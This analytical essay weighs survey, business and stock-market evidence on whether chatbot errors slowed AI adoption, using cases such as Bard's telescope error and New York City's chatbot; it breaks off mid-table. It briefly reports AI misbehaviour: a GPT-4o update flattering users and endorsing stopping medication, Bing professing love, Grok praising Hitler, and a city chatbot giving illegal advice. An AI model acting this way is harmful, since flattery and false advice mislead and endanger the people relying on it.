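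Age groups show the same mismatch between attitudes and use. Adults under 50 are twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, but those under 30 are more likely than people 30 and over to expect AI to harm society.

The figures for several countries come from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research center at Oxford. Its *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) covered six countries, and its *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) added Australia, Finland and Norway, so some of the increase may come from the different mix of countries. *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) gives the 2026 results. Comfort with AI-made news is an especially indirect measure of trust in chatbots, since someone who dislikes newspapers replacing reporters with AI may still ask ChatGPT about the news.

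At any given time, people who trust chatbots are more likely to use them. The Reuters Institute's larger annual survey reached almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 44% of users trusted the news they got from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. Markets with more trust also had more use, and the link was much stronger than for social media. The direction of cause is unclear. People who trust chatbots may be more willing to try them, and people who try them may find them better than they expected. More than half of users didn't say they trusted the news they got from chatbots.

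The two patterns are consistent if distrust leads people to check before it leads them to quit. Suppose an unnoticed error wastes 25 minutes, with the other numbers as before. A user who thinks the chatbot is right 90% of the time gains slightly more by not checking (6.5 minutes against 6). If that estimate falls to 80%, checking becomes better (5 minutes against 3). Using the chatbot is still better than not using it, so the user starts checking its answers but uses it just as often.

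There are some signs of this kind of checking. People who click through from a chatbot's news answer to the original source are more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they want to verify the answer. In 2026, 16% of programmers said they visited Stack Overflow more often to check where AI answers came from, a smaller share than the year before.

If this explanation is right, distrust should keep more people away from chatbots on subjects where answers are difficult to check, such as health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 3,488 US adults conducted in June 2026. Of those more excited than concerned about AI, 60% used chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those more concerned than excited. This fits the explanation, but the question was about AI in general, and people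 worry about AI for many reasons besides accuracy.

Inaccuracy also seems to keep some people from using chatbots at all. Gottfried and colleagues asked the half of US adults who don't use them why not. Distrust of the information was a major reason for 45% and a minor one for another 30%. Lack of interest (60%) and worries about personal data (54%) were more common major reasons, and respondents could name several. About 23% of all US adults are non-users for whom inaccuracy is a major reason. Not all of them would start if chatbots became perfectly reliable, since many are also uninterested or worried about privacy. But this is the clearest evidence in these surveys that unreliability has limited adoption among the public. About two-thirds of non-users think they are unlikely to start within a year.

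### Sensible users or unnoticed errors

People who judge risk sensibly should check answers more when a mistake would do them more harm, and some say they do. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, half of those who had seen AI answers in search results trusted them, but many said they verified answers about health or politics elsewhere. Yet only 33% of those who had seen AI answers said they always or often clicked on the links, and 28% said they rarely or never did. The real rate of checking may be lower, because people like to seem careful in surveys. But skipping the links is reasonable for a question about a film's running time, so these percentages alone can't show whether people check too little.

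Google once argued for letting users decide which answers to check. When it gave its chatbot Bard a button for checking answers in 2023, a journalist asked why Bard didn't check them automatically. A senior director of product replied that checking was often unnecessary, since nobody needs to verify a poem. Raicu, in *Certainly, Here is a Blog Post*, published in March 2024, objected that checking was critical for other requests and asked how many of ChatGPT's hundred million weekly users knew that they shouldn't rely on it for facts. The director's answer is reasonable if users can tell which requests need checking, but Raicu's objection matters most if they accept a confident answer about something like taxes without checking it.

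Many people now know that chatbots make mistakes, but a person can know this and still greatly underestimate how often it happens. Suppose 20 of a chatbot's 100 answers are wrong and the user notices 5 of them. The chatbot then seems to the user to be right 95% of the time. If a correct answer saves 10 minutes and an unnoticed error wastes 60, the user expects to gain 6.5 minutes from each unchecked answer. The user would expect the same gain from checking, so checking seems pointless. In fact, the user loses an average of 4 minutes on each unchecked answer. The user has reasoned sensibly, but from a wrong estimate of the chatbot's accuracy.

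Users correct their estimate of a chatbot's accuracy only if they discover its errors. Programmers learn about a tool's reliability when its code crashes, which is probably one reason they distrust AI tools and use them anyway. The first explanation fits their behavior well, and it also fits the use of chatbots for drafts. The second explanation seems stronger for facts that users can't easily check, because people are poor at spotting wrong answers by reading them and may never learn that they were misled. How much each explanation contributes overall is uncertain, because these surveys don't compare how accurate people think chatbots are on a given task with how accurate they really are.

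It is hard to tell whether either explanation fits the use of chatbots for health. About a third of US adults use them for at least one of eight health purposes that Pew asked about, and a quarter use them to diagnose symptoms. Common reasons include speed (28% of all adults) and low cost (22%). An answer may be worth far more than ten minutes to someone who would otherwise wait weeks for an appointment or go without one, so accepting some risk could be sensible. Of those who use chatbots for health, 47% find the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful, and 5% not helpful. But a patient may well find a clear explanation of a lab result helpful even if it is wrong.

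## Where unreliability did slow adoption

Businesses have more reason than people at home to hold back from using an unreliable chatbot. A person can ignore a wrong answer, but a chatbot that serves customers may repeat the mistake thousands of times under the company's name. In November 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch, Marcus argued that unreliability was having this effect: "Commercial progress has been halting precisely because the tech simply isn't reliable."

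He presumably used "halting" to mean slow and uneven, because he also acknowledged that hundreds of millions of people had tried ChatGPT and that it helped some of them with brainstorming, writing and coding. He claimed that businesses were slow to adopt the technology and that errors were the reason, but he offered little evidence for either. His main evidence was that many large companies were "somewhat underwhelmed" by their results and that a Microsoft insider had doubts about the company's AI products.

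### Was business adoption slow?

Companies investing in AI were adopting generative AI faster than they had expected. S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025) draws on an online survey of 1,006 people, conducted from October 21 to November 25, 2024, almost exactly when Marcus was writing. Of the organizations investing in AI, 60% were using generative AI. A year earlier, only 47% had expected to be using it by then.

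AI was still rare among US businesses as a whole. The best source is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which samples 1.2 million employers of all sizes. From September 2023 the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share answering yes rose from 3.7% to about 10% by late 2025. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts the growth in the year to September 2025 at 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, which implies a share of about 6% when Marcus wrote. He was right that few businesses used AI to make what they sold, but it is hard to describe adoption as halting when the share grew by about two-thirds in a year.

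The same survey later produced a false alarm. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart in which AI use among companies with at least 250 employees fell from about 14% to 12% over the summer. Nobody can tell how long the dip would have lasted, because the Bureau changed its question that November to cover AI "in any of its business functions". Willison (2026) updated the chart in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* and found that, on the new question, the rate for large companies rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October.

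By late 2026, businesses of every size were using AI more. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists the Census results for all US employers, and the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs a similar survey.

| Who counts as a user | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| US employers that used AI in any business function in the past two weeks (Kent Applied) | 17.3%, November 2025 | 24.6%, early October 2026 |
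| UK businesses with 10 or more staff that use at least one AI technology (ONS) | about 12%, September 2023 | about 35%, June 2026 |
| US workers who use generative AI for their jobs (Allen) | 31%, November 2024 | 41%, November 2025 |

The first two rows cover all kinds of AI, so the figures for chatbots alone would be lower. Only 18% of the UK businesses used large language models. The Census figures also come from the minority of businesses that reply. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) gives a response rate of around 10% for the three months when the Bureau asked extra questions about AI, though about 117,000 businesses still replied. Since mid-October the Bureau has had to ask about "Super Intelligence", the US government's new name for AI. The first two results with that wording were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the change seems to have made little difference.

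Higher figures usually describe a different population. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) states that more than half of all businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. But the underlying figure of 55.9% covers only businesses in the payment records of Ramp, a corporate card company, as Benaich (2026) explains in *AI adoption in 2026*. Ramp's customers may well be keener on new software than the average business. Counting workers instead of firms also raises the figure, because more than half of US firms have fewer than five employees, while large firms employ most of the workforce and use AI more. In a November 2025 survey of executives cited by Allen, firms that used AI employed 78% of the workforce.

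Most of this use is shallow. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of the US businesses using AI did so in three or fewer business functions, and only 10% of the UK businesses using it told the ONS that they used it extensively. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 37% of 1,719 respondents credited AI with at least some of their organization's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. Marcus's remark that companies were underwhelmed has therefore proved more accurate than his remark about halting progress. But companies can be underwhelmed for reasons other than unreliability, such as a tool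 saving only a few minutes a day.

### Abandoned projects and the 95% figure

The strongest survey evidence for Marcus is how many AI projects companies abandoned. Of the projects that reached the trial stage, known as proof of concept, organizations surveyed by S&P Global said they had abandoned an average of 46% before production. The share of companies that abandoned most of their AI projects rose from 17% in the 2023 survey to 42% in 2024.

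Starting more projects would not by itself raise the share that fail, so something had got worse. S&P Global blamed haste, saying that executives wanted generative AI quickly and some teams chose poor uses for it. Errors were also part of the problem. When asked about the challenges of their AI projects, 29% of respondents chose confidence in accuracy, the same share as chose budget limits. Staff resistance (28%), customer resistance (27%) and lack of skills (27%) were almost as common. Falling confidence in accuracy also seemed to be reviving interest in older AI systems that follow fixed rules. Accuracy was therefore a leading obstacle, but these figures don't show that it was the main one. The question about abandonment also covered every kind of AI, and dropping a project after a trial is not a failure, because trials are meant to help companies decide whether to proceed.

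A more famous figure comes from a report by Project NANDA, a group at the MIT Media Lab. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported its finding that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. According to Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025), the report found that 5% of pilots were "extracting millions in value" and that the rest had "no measurable P&L impact", meaning no effect that a company could find in its profit and loss accounts. By that test, a chatbot that saves every employee an hour a week counts as a failure if nobody traces the saved time to the accounts. Gintenreiter's *The GenAI Divide* (2025) also attributes the high failure rate to a very strict definition of success.

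The report's other numbers give a milder picture. Rossman Partners' *State of AI Report by MIT* lists how far organizations got with two kinds of tool:

| Tool | Tried in a pilot | In use | In use, as a share of those piloted |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Copilot | over 80% | about 40% | about half |
| Systems built for one company or task | 20% | 5% | a quarter |

Most organizations without a custom system in production had never piloted one. Of the organizations that had run a pilot, about three-quarters had not put the system into use, which is a high failure rate but not 95%. The sample was also small. Fortune mentions 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, while the report itself describes 52 interviews and 153 survey responses.

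The report's main explanations were that the tools fitted badly into existing work, broke easily and did not learn from feedback or remember context, not that they gave false answers. Some of these faults count as unreliability in a broad sense, since a tool that forgets a customer's instructions will give bad answers. But they are not hallucination, and a model with perfect factual recall could have all of them.

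### Why businesses hold back

Errors play a smaller role in surveys of businesses that don't use AI. From November 2025 to February 2026, the Census Bureau asked businesses with no plans to use AI in the next six months why not. North Carolina's results closely track the national ones, according to Smith's *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses*. In that state, 63% answered that AI did not apply to their business. The next most common answers were lack of knowledge and worries about privacy or security, at 22% each. Figures from the NC Department of Commerce show that only 13% thought the technology was not mature enough, the published answer closest to unreliability. That 13% is about 7% of all businesses in the state, since 56% had no plans to use AI.

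The British government's AI Adoption Research (2026) surveyed 3,500 businesses by telephone between February and May 2025. When asked which factors prevented them from adopting AI, or had done so in the past, 71% said they had not identified a use for it and 60% said they lacked skills. But accuracy was not among the listed answers, so a business that distrusted chatbots would have had to choose another. Some may have chosen "no identified use" because they thought the obvious uses were too risky. In 100 longer interviews, accuracy and data security were the two most common challenges in using AI safely, but most interviewees said such worries had neither prevented nor delayed their use of AI.

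People cite accuracy more often when researchers offer it as an answer or let them explain their reasons. In a 2026 study reported in Tech.co's *82% of Businesses Are Experiencing Barriers To Exploring AI*, 31% of business leaders named accuracy as a barrier, just behind data security at 33%. These were barriers to using AI more deeply, mostly at businesses that had already started using it. The San Francisco Fed found that some small firms had deliberately decided against AI in 2024, for reasons that included accuracy, intellectual property and the importance of human contact. Errors keep some businesses from adopting AI, but they more often limit what a business does with it after adoption. The second part of Marcus's claim, that progress was slow "precisely" because of unreliability, is too strong.

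### Deployments that errors delayed, shrank or ended

Unlike surveys, individual cases can show whether a company pulled back after an error. In December 2024 the BBC complained to Apple about an iPhone feature that used AI to summarize notifications. The feature had condensed BBC headlines into a false report that the man accused of murdering UnitedHealthcare's chief executive had shot himself. Apple suspended the summaries for news apps in January 2025. Errors were plainly the cause, since the feature was already running and no court or regulator had ordered Apple to stop. Later that year Apple brought the summaries back as an option, with a warning that they might change a headline's meaning.

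Apple's other, larger retreat involved its voice assistant, Siri. In June 2024 it announced features that would let Siri draw on a user's messages and calendar and take actions in apps, but in March 2025 it postponed them. Craig Federighi, the head of software, later explained that the first design had not worked reliably enough and that Apple had needed to rebuild it. The problem was more that Siri failed to carry out requests than that it invented facts, and Apple's own software was as much the cause as its language models. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini models would support the new Siri.

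Amazon demonstrated a chatbot version of its Alexa assistant in September 2023 but did not unveil the finished product, Alexa+, until February 2025. In January 2025, Rohit Prasad, who led the work, told the Financial Times that hallucinations had to be close to zero and that the industry had not yet solved this problem. But Prasad also said slow responses were a problem, and Amazon had to connect the new model to many existing services and devices. Errors explain some of the 17-month wait, though nobody outside Amazon can say how much. Amazon opened Alexa+ to everyone in the United States in February 2026.

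McDonald's is a well-known but unconvincing example. In June 2024 the company decided to end a trial of automated drive-through ordering at more than 100 US restaurants, after customers had posted videos of absurdly wrong orders. Mistakes probably contributed to the decision, though McDonald's did not publicly give them as the reason. But the trial began in 2021 and used an IBM speech-recognition product from before ChatGPT, so its failure is weak evidence about chatbots built on large language models. McDonald's also said at the time that it still expected voice ordering to be part of its future.

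Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that a chatbot built with OpenAI was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, the work of 700 people. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered, and Klarna began recruiting human agents again. The chatbot went on handling most of the chats, though news reports often treated the recruiting as a reversal. Siemiatkowski's complaint was about service quality in general, which includes customers' frustration at being unable to reach a person.

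New York City's chatbot is the clearest case of errors ending a deployment, and it shows how long that can take. The city released it in the fall of 2023 to help business owners understand local rules. In 2024 two news organizations, The Markup and THE CITY, tested it and found that it gave illegal advice. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that it told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, suggested that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, and failed to give the correct minimum wage.

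The city kept the chatbot online. The Markup (2024) reported that, before the tests became public, the commissioner responsible for small businesses had told a panel that the government could not lose people's trust "even one time". After they were published, Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix the problems. The city improved some answers, told users not to treat them as legal advice, and seems to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would answer. These changes made the chatbot less risky but also less useful, since the city had meant business owners to rely on it for this kind of advice.

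Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026, and the city took it down by February 4. Mamdani presented this as a way to save money, but the chatbot cost only about $500,000, and the city's budget gap was $12 billion. He probably wouldn't have chosen such a small item without the chatbot's errors, since a member of his transition team had learned of the chatbot from news reports about them. Mismanagement may also have played a part, because the NYC Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* concluded that the city had run the wider project poorly. The city withdrew the chatbot almost two years after its failure became public, and only after a change of mayor. By July, the city government had started to embrace AI again, according to City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will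 he?* (2026).

Errors were clearly the main cause of the setbacks with Apple's summaries and New York's chatbot, and an important cause with Siri. With Alexa, they were one of several causes. Klarna's problem was broader than errors, and McDonald's used a different technology. In most of these cases, the company or city stayed interested in AI and tried again.

### Coding, law and medicine

If unreliability decides where businesses use chatbots, they should use them most where mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch. Programming fits this pattern. Programmers can test code by running it, and most of those in Stack Overflow's surveys use AI tools. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 32% of respondents said their organization had decided not to buy some software because it could build its own with AI coding agents, which write and test code with little supervision. Few other professions have used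 AI to replace something they once bought.

Among businesses, though, writing is a more common use than coding, because most businesses don't develop software. Bonney and colleagues found that among businesses whose employees used generative AI, 85% reported using it for writing or editing, 50% for finding information or technical help, and 47% for analyzing documents. In McKinsey's survey, 47% of respondents said their organization was rolling out chatbots widely, compared with about 20% for coding agents. The popularity of writing fits the idea that people use chatbots where errors do little harm, but that idea is less consistent with how many businesses use them to find information.

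Comparisons between industries support the idea even less. Mistakes are expensive in finance and law, yet in November 2025 63% of workers in finance and 62% in professional services, which include law firms, used generative AI for work, compared with 41% of all workers, according to Allen. In May 2026, 34% of finance and insurance businesses used AI, compared with about 14% of retailers, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The kind of work seems to explain these differences better than the cost of errors. Bankers and lawyers spend their days reading and writing, so a chatbot could do more of their tasks than of a shop assistant's or a bricklayer's.

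Lawyers have adopted AI under rules that make them responsible for checking its output. In July 2024 the American Bar Association advised US lawyers that they could use generative AI but had to review what it produced, more carefully for riskier tasks. In the association's surveys, the share of lawyers using AI rose from 11% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, when chatbots made far more mistakes than they do now. More recent official figures don't separate lawyers from accountants, engineers and other professionals.

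Medicine has followed a similar course. A doctor who uses AI to draft a patient's notes is still responsible for their contents. The American Medical Association found that 66% of US physicians used some form of AI in their work in 2024, up from 38% the year before. In the Census survey that ended on November 1, 2026, 25.3% of health care and social assistance businesses reported using AI, compared with 25.0% of all employers, according to Kent Applied. Nursing and residential care homes used it at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services, which again suggests that the amount of paperwork affects adoption.

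Fear of errors shows more clearly in how businesses use AI than in which businesses use it. In the British government's survey, 67% of businesses using AI reported significant human input or checking, 17% reported some, and only 2% reported none. Large businesses that used AI or planned to were far more likely to use it in IT (90%) than in legal work (28%). Legal departments may have other reasons for caution, such as confidentiality, but such a wide gap fits the idea that people hesitate to use chatbots where a mistake could be serious.

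### Speed and supervision

Unreliability seems to have delayed particular products more than it kept chatbots out of whole fields. Apple, Amazon and New York City all lost time to errors. Competition could shorten such delays. Google held back its chatbot because it gave too many wrong answers, then released it to avoid falling behind ChatGPT, as Lazzaro (2023) recounted in *Generative A.I.'s hallucination problem*. The delay across the whole economy is harder to measure because nobody knows how quickly businesses would have adopted a chatbot that made no mistakes. Many would still have lacked the skills to use it or seen no reason to.

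Errors did limit the use of chatbots for unsupervised work. Businesses let chatbots draft, search and summarize in almost every office profession, but they usually keep a person responsible for the result. New York's chatbot gave legal advice directly to the public without that supervision, and Klarna moved back toward supervised use.

This boundary appears to have shifted as models have improved. The best evidence is the spread of AI agents, which carry out tasks with less supervision than chatbots need. McKinsey found that 40% of organizations with annual revenue above $1 billion were rolling agents out widely in at least one part of the business in 2026, up from 27% in 2025. Among smaller organizations, the share stayed at 22%. Better models alone don't seem to explain this difference, since smaller organizations can buy the same models. Large companies may be better able to pay for the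 testing and monitoring that make an unreliable system safe enough to use.

The Census figures don't show a clear response to the accuracy gains of 2026 either. The share of US employers using AI grew by about 42% between November 2025 and early October 2026, compared with 68% in the year to September 2025 on an older, narrower question. The slower growth isn't evidence that accuracy doesn't matter, because the two questions aren't comparable and growth rates usually fall as a share gets larger. But businesses that haven't found a use for chatbots have little reason to notice that they now make fewer mistakes.

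## What public failures cost the suppliers

If unreliability drives customers away, a supplier whose chatbot fails in public should lose users, revenue or market value. Several suppliers had such failures between 2022 and 2026. Most withdrew or changed a product within days, but lasting losses are much harder to find.

### Galactica and Google's caution

On November 17, 2022, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Meta took down the public demo of its language model Galactica after an outcry. It had launched the demo three days earlier. Meta had promoted Galactica as a tool for scientists that could summarize research and solve math problems, according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica*. Its training data included 48 million scientific papers, but like ChatGPT, it wrote plausible text that was sometimes false, and some of it was offensive. Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New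 AI For Science Because It's Broken and Terrible* quotes Meta's statement that it had "paused the demo for now" and that researchers could still use the models. LeCun complained that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it".

Galactica had no paying customers, so Meta was reacting to critics, not lost sales. The episode may have made Meta more careful, since it at first offered its next major model, LLaMA, only to approved researchers. ChatGPT also invented facts, yet it attracted more than 100 million monthly users within two months of its release. One likely reason for the difference is that Meta had promised a tool for science, where accuracy is essential, and scientists were well placed to spot the errors. OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a research preview and warned that it made mistakes.

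Google had held back its own chatbot, partly to protect its reputation. At a company meeting in December 2022, employees asked whether Google had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, answered that Google had more reputation to lose than a small startup and had to move more carefully, CNBC reported. This concern affected Google before any customers left, but it led the company to delay the product rather than make it reliable. The caution didn't last long after ChatGPT's launch.

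### Bard's telescope error

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on Monday, February 6, 2023. In an advertisement, Bard suggested telling a nine-year-old that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. But the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope had taken the first one in 2004. Reuters pointed out the mistake on Wednesday.

That day, shares of Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 7.68%, from $107.64 to $99.37, after dropping as low as $98.04, according to IOL's *Google's parent company loses more than $100 billion over wrong AI chatbot* (2023). Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value. Many news outlets blamed the error in their headlines, including The National in *Google Bard error wipes $100bn from Alphabet's market cap* (2023). The case became the standard example of how much a false answer can cost a supplier.

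In Reuters's *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, Coulter and Bensinger blamed the drop on both Bard's wrong answer and a Google event that had "failed to dazzle" and fed worries that the company was losing ground to Microsoft. Google held the event in Paris that same Wednesday, a day after Microsoft presented a version of Bing with OpenAI's technology. Microsoft's shares rose 3% on its plans to put ChatGPT into its products, according to The Conversation's *Google's search business doesn't have to be killed by AI chatbots*.

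Worries about competition probably explain most of the fall. Bard had no public users to lose, since Google planned to open it to the public a few weeks later (Prakash, 2023, *Tech leaders from Google search boss Prabhakar Raghavan to Apple cofounder*). The fall also seems too large for a mistake that Google could correct in a minute, since $100 billion was about 20 months of Alphabet's profit at its 2022 level. A threat to its search business could plausibly reduce Alphabet's value by that much.

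About a week after Microsoft's own launch, the engineer Dmitri Brereton showed that Bing had also made mistakes in its demonstration, including misstating figures from a financial report by the clothing company Gap. Those errors were arguably worse, because people make decisions based on company accounts, but Microsoft's shares did not fall by a comparable amount. If investors had been reacting to false answers in themselves, both companies' shares should have fallen.

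However, the error probably did matter. Alphabet's shares had risen by more than 4% on Tuesday, when Microsoft presented Bing, so the competing product alone had not alarmed investors. They may have taken a mistake in an advertisement that Google had presumably checked as a sign that the company was rushing and that its technology was behind. In that case, the error mattered because of what it implied about competition, and the effects of the error and the competition cannot be fully separated.

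An event study can at least remove the effect of the wider market. Researchers estimate how a share normally moves with the market, and subtract the movement they would have expected on the day. The remainder is the abnormal return:

$$AR_t = R_t - (\alpha + \beta R_{m,t})$$

Here $R_t$ is the share's return on day $t$, $R_{m,t}$ is the market's return, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from an earlier period. The S&P 500 fell about 1.1% on the day of Bard's error. If Alphabet normally moved one for one with the index ($\alpha = 0$, $\beta = 1$), its abnormal return was −7.7% + 1.1% = −6.6%.

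The choice of benchmark can change the answer considerably. *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), by the economic consulting firm Brattle, warns that bad news for one company can also move its competitors' shares. If researchers compared Alphabet's 7.7% fall with a competitor's 3% gain from the same news, the abnormal return would be −10.7%. Three percentage points of that would be the competitor's gain, counted as Alphabet's loss. Neither figure shows how much of the fall the telescope error caused.

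The fall was large but not extraordinary. It was Alphabet's biggest in one day since October 2022, when the shares fell 9% on weak results, according to AGCC's *The morning market report*. The shares lost roughly another 4% on Thursday, but by early April they had risen above their price before the error. In January 2026 Alphabet's market value passed $4 trillion, about three times its value after the fall.

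Google responded to the error by stressing the importance of rigorous testing, and six weeks later it opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain. Bard still made many mistakes, so the stock market's reaction had not persuaded Google to wait until it was reliable. Google renamed the chatbot Gemini in February 2024.

By late 2025, Gemini had become ChatGPT's strongest competitor despite one of the most famous errors in the industry's history, so any damage to its reputation had faded or mattered little. Between August and November, its monthly users grew by about 30% to 346 million, while ChatGPT's grew by about 5% to 810 million, according to Sensor Tower data cited by The Information. OpenAI was worried about Gemini, and Altman declared a "code red" and delayed other projects to concentrate on ChatGPT.

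### Later failures, from Bing to Grok

Bing's next problem was its behavior in long conversations. In February 2023 it insisted to one user that it was still 2022, and it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Within days Microsoft limited conversations to five questions each, then began relaxing the limit the following week. In March Microsoft announced that Bing had passed 100 million daily users for the first time. Bing's share of the search market grew by less than a percentage point that year, to 3.4%, according to StatCounter figures reported by Bloomberg. So the episode didn't visibly drive people away, though Bing might have gained more without it.

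Google had a more embarrassing failure in May 2024, when it began showing AI Overviews to all US users of its search engine. Some of the overviews presented jokes from websites as real advice, such as putting glue on pizza and eating a small rock every day. By the end of the month Google had announced more than a dozen changes, including less use of satire and users' posts as sources. Alphabet's shares stayed within a few percent of their earlier price. Google extended the feature to six more countries in August, and by October it was reaching more than a billion people a month, whether or not they had chosen to use it. Google evidently didn't expect the errors to harm its business much, or it would have expanded more slowly.

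In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it so agreeable that it praised absurd business plans and endorsed one user's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release. It later explained that it had given more weight in training to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened other safeguards against flattery. Some of its expert testers had felt before the release that something was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead, partly because the users who tried the update seemed to like it.

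This matters for the argument that customers discipline suppliers, because users' ratings had helped cause the fault that public criticism then quickly corrected. The episode had no visible effect on ChatGPT's growth, which sped up in the first half of 2025. Users reacted more strongly in August, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. So many complained about losing the older model that the company soon restored it for paying subscribers.

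Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had the worst failure of that year. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an update in July 2025 relaxed Grok's safety filters, after which it produced antisemitic statements and praised Hitler. xAI removed the posts, temporarily stopped Grok from writing text, and acknowledged that the incident was serious. Less than a week later, the US Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, on the same terms as contracts with three competitors. In June 2026, *ChatGPT's market share slips below 50% for first time* (Mehta, 2026) named Grok among the assistants that people were moving to. Grok's failure was one of values and control rather than factual accuracy, but since it didn't shut xAI out of the market for long, a lesser failure such as an invented book title is unlikely to shut a supplier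 out either.

No factual error by a chatbot in 2026 has become as famous as Bard's. The most serious ones concern the war in Iran. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists a report that in March Gemini and Grok misidentified a real photograph of a graveyard for victims of the strike on a school in Minab as a picture of an unrelated disaster. Two days earlier, Grok had reportedly called a genuine video of Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, an AI fake. Such errors can do harm that Bard's mistake about a telescope couldn't, because they give people a reason to dismiss evidence of real events. But Gemini kept gaining users that spring.

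The suppliers usually reacted within days, which is some evidence that they care about their reputations. However, they mostly fixed the behavior that had embarrassed them. For example, limiting Bing's conversations to five questions made it less likely to tell users that it loved them, but did not help it read financial reports more accurately.

### Event studies of AI failures

Individual cases can mislead, because people remember the ones with striking numbers. Event studies of many incidents should give a better idea of the typical cost, but few exist, and they mostly cover companies that use AI, not those that supply chatbots.

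*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that they reduced the companies' value on average. Small companies lost more than large ones, and recent failures cost more than older ones. Accuracy failures did the most damage, followed by those of safety, privacy and fairness. The study is the best evidence that investors punish unreliability. The difference between small and large companies may explain why the biggest suppliers seem to lose little, since one bad product is a small part of what Alphabet or Microsoft sells.

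Another study found much larger losses, but it's too small to generalize from. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) covers five US firms and reports an average cumulative abnormal return, the sum of the daily abnormal returns, of −21.04%. The loss for the financial industry as a whole was 0.13% over three days. With only five firms, one very large loss can dominate the average. If four firms had lost 1.3% each and the fifth had lost 100%, the average would be −21.04%.

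Investors may also mark down companies' shares for the risk of failures before any happen. *The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) studied US companies outside the technology industry around the release of ChatGPT, using environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings to measure how well they managed social risks. From one trading day before the release to ten days after it, the fifth of companies with the lowest ratings had abnormal returns of −2.9%, and the fifth with the highest had about +1.0%. The gap was wider among companies more exposed to AI and was most closely related to ratings for privacy and data security.

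If Ceccarelli and Wang are right, an event study of a later incident will understate the cost, because the share price already reflects some expected failures and moves only if the incident is worse than expected. A company with a reputation for carelessness could then lose less on the day of a failure than a careful one, even though its reputation had cost it more market value overall. But their evidence is about general ratings of risk management, and about privacy more than accuracy, so it doesn't show that investors were thinking about false answers.

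Event studies of share prices also miss OpenAI and xAI, the suppliers that matter most here, because both were private at the time of their failures in 2025 and had no daily share price. Investors value private companies when they raise money, but months can pass between funding rounds, and much else happens in that time.

Slow losses are just as hard to see in a share price. Suppose a share normally moves by about 2% a day in either direction. A sudden loss of 5% stands out, at two and a half times the usual movement. But over a year of 250 trading days, random movements of that size add up to about 32% (2% × √250). If wrong answers gradually eroded customers' trust and the company lost the same 5% of its value over the year as they drifted away, nobody could pick that out from the share price.

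Companies' reports to investors show which failures they consider financially important. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings of the companies involved, and found that they had disclosed the relevant type of risk in about half of the matched cases. They disclosed technical failures far more often than harms to society, and disclosure seemed to catch up only where somebody could hold the company to account. The researchers suggest linking the incidents to fines, lawsuits and share prices to learn whether the undisclosed ones cost the companies anything. Until then, the typical cost of a public AI failure remains uncertain.

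### Whether people switch for reliability

ChatGPT's share of the market is more direct evidence of what users do. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026), published in June, announced that the share had fallen below 50% for the first time that March. It had been 65.3% in December 2024, according to John (2026), in *ChatGpt's market share falls below 50%, competitors advance*. The table combines the number of monthly users that John gives with the market shares for May 2026 in Hale (2026), in *The end of the AI honeymoon?*

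| Assistant | Monthly users | Market share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.1 billion | 46.4% |
| Gemini | 662 million | 27.7% |
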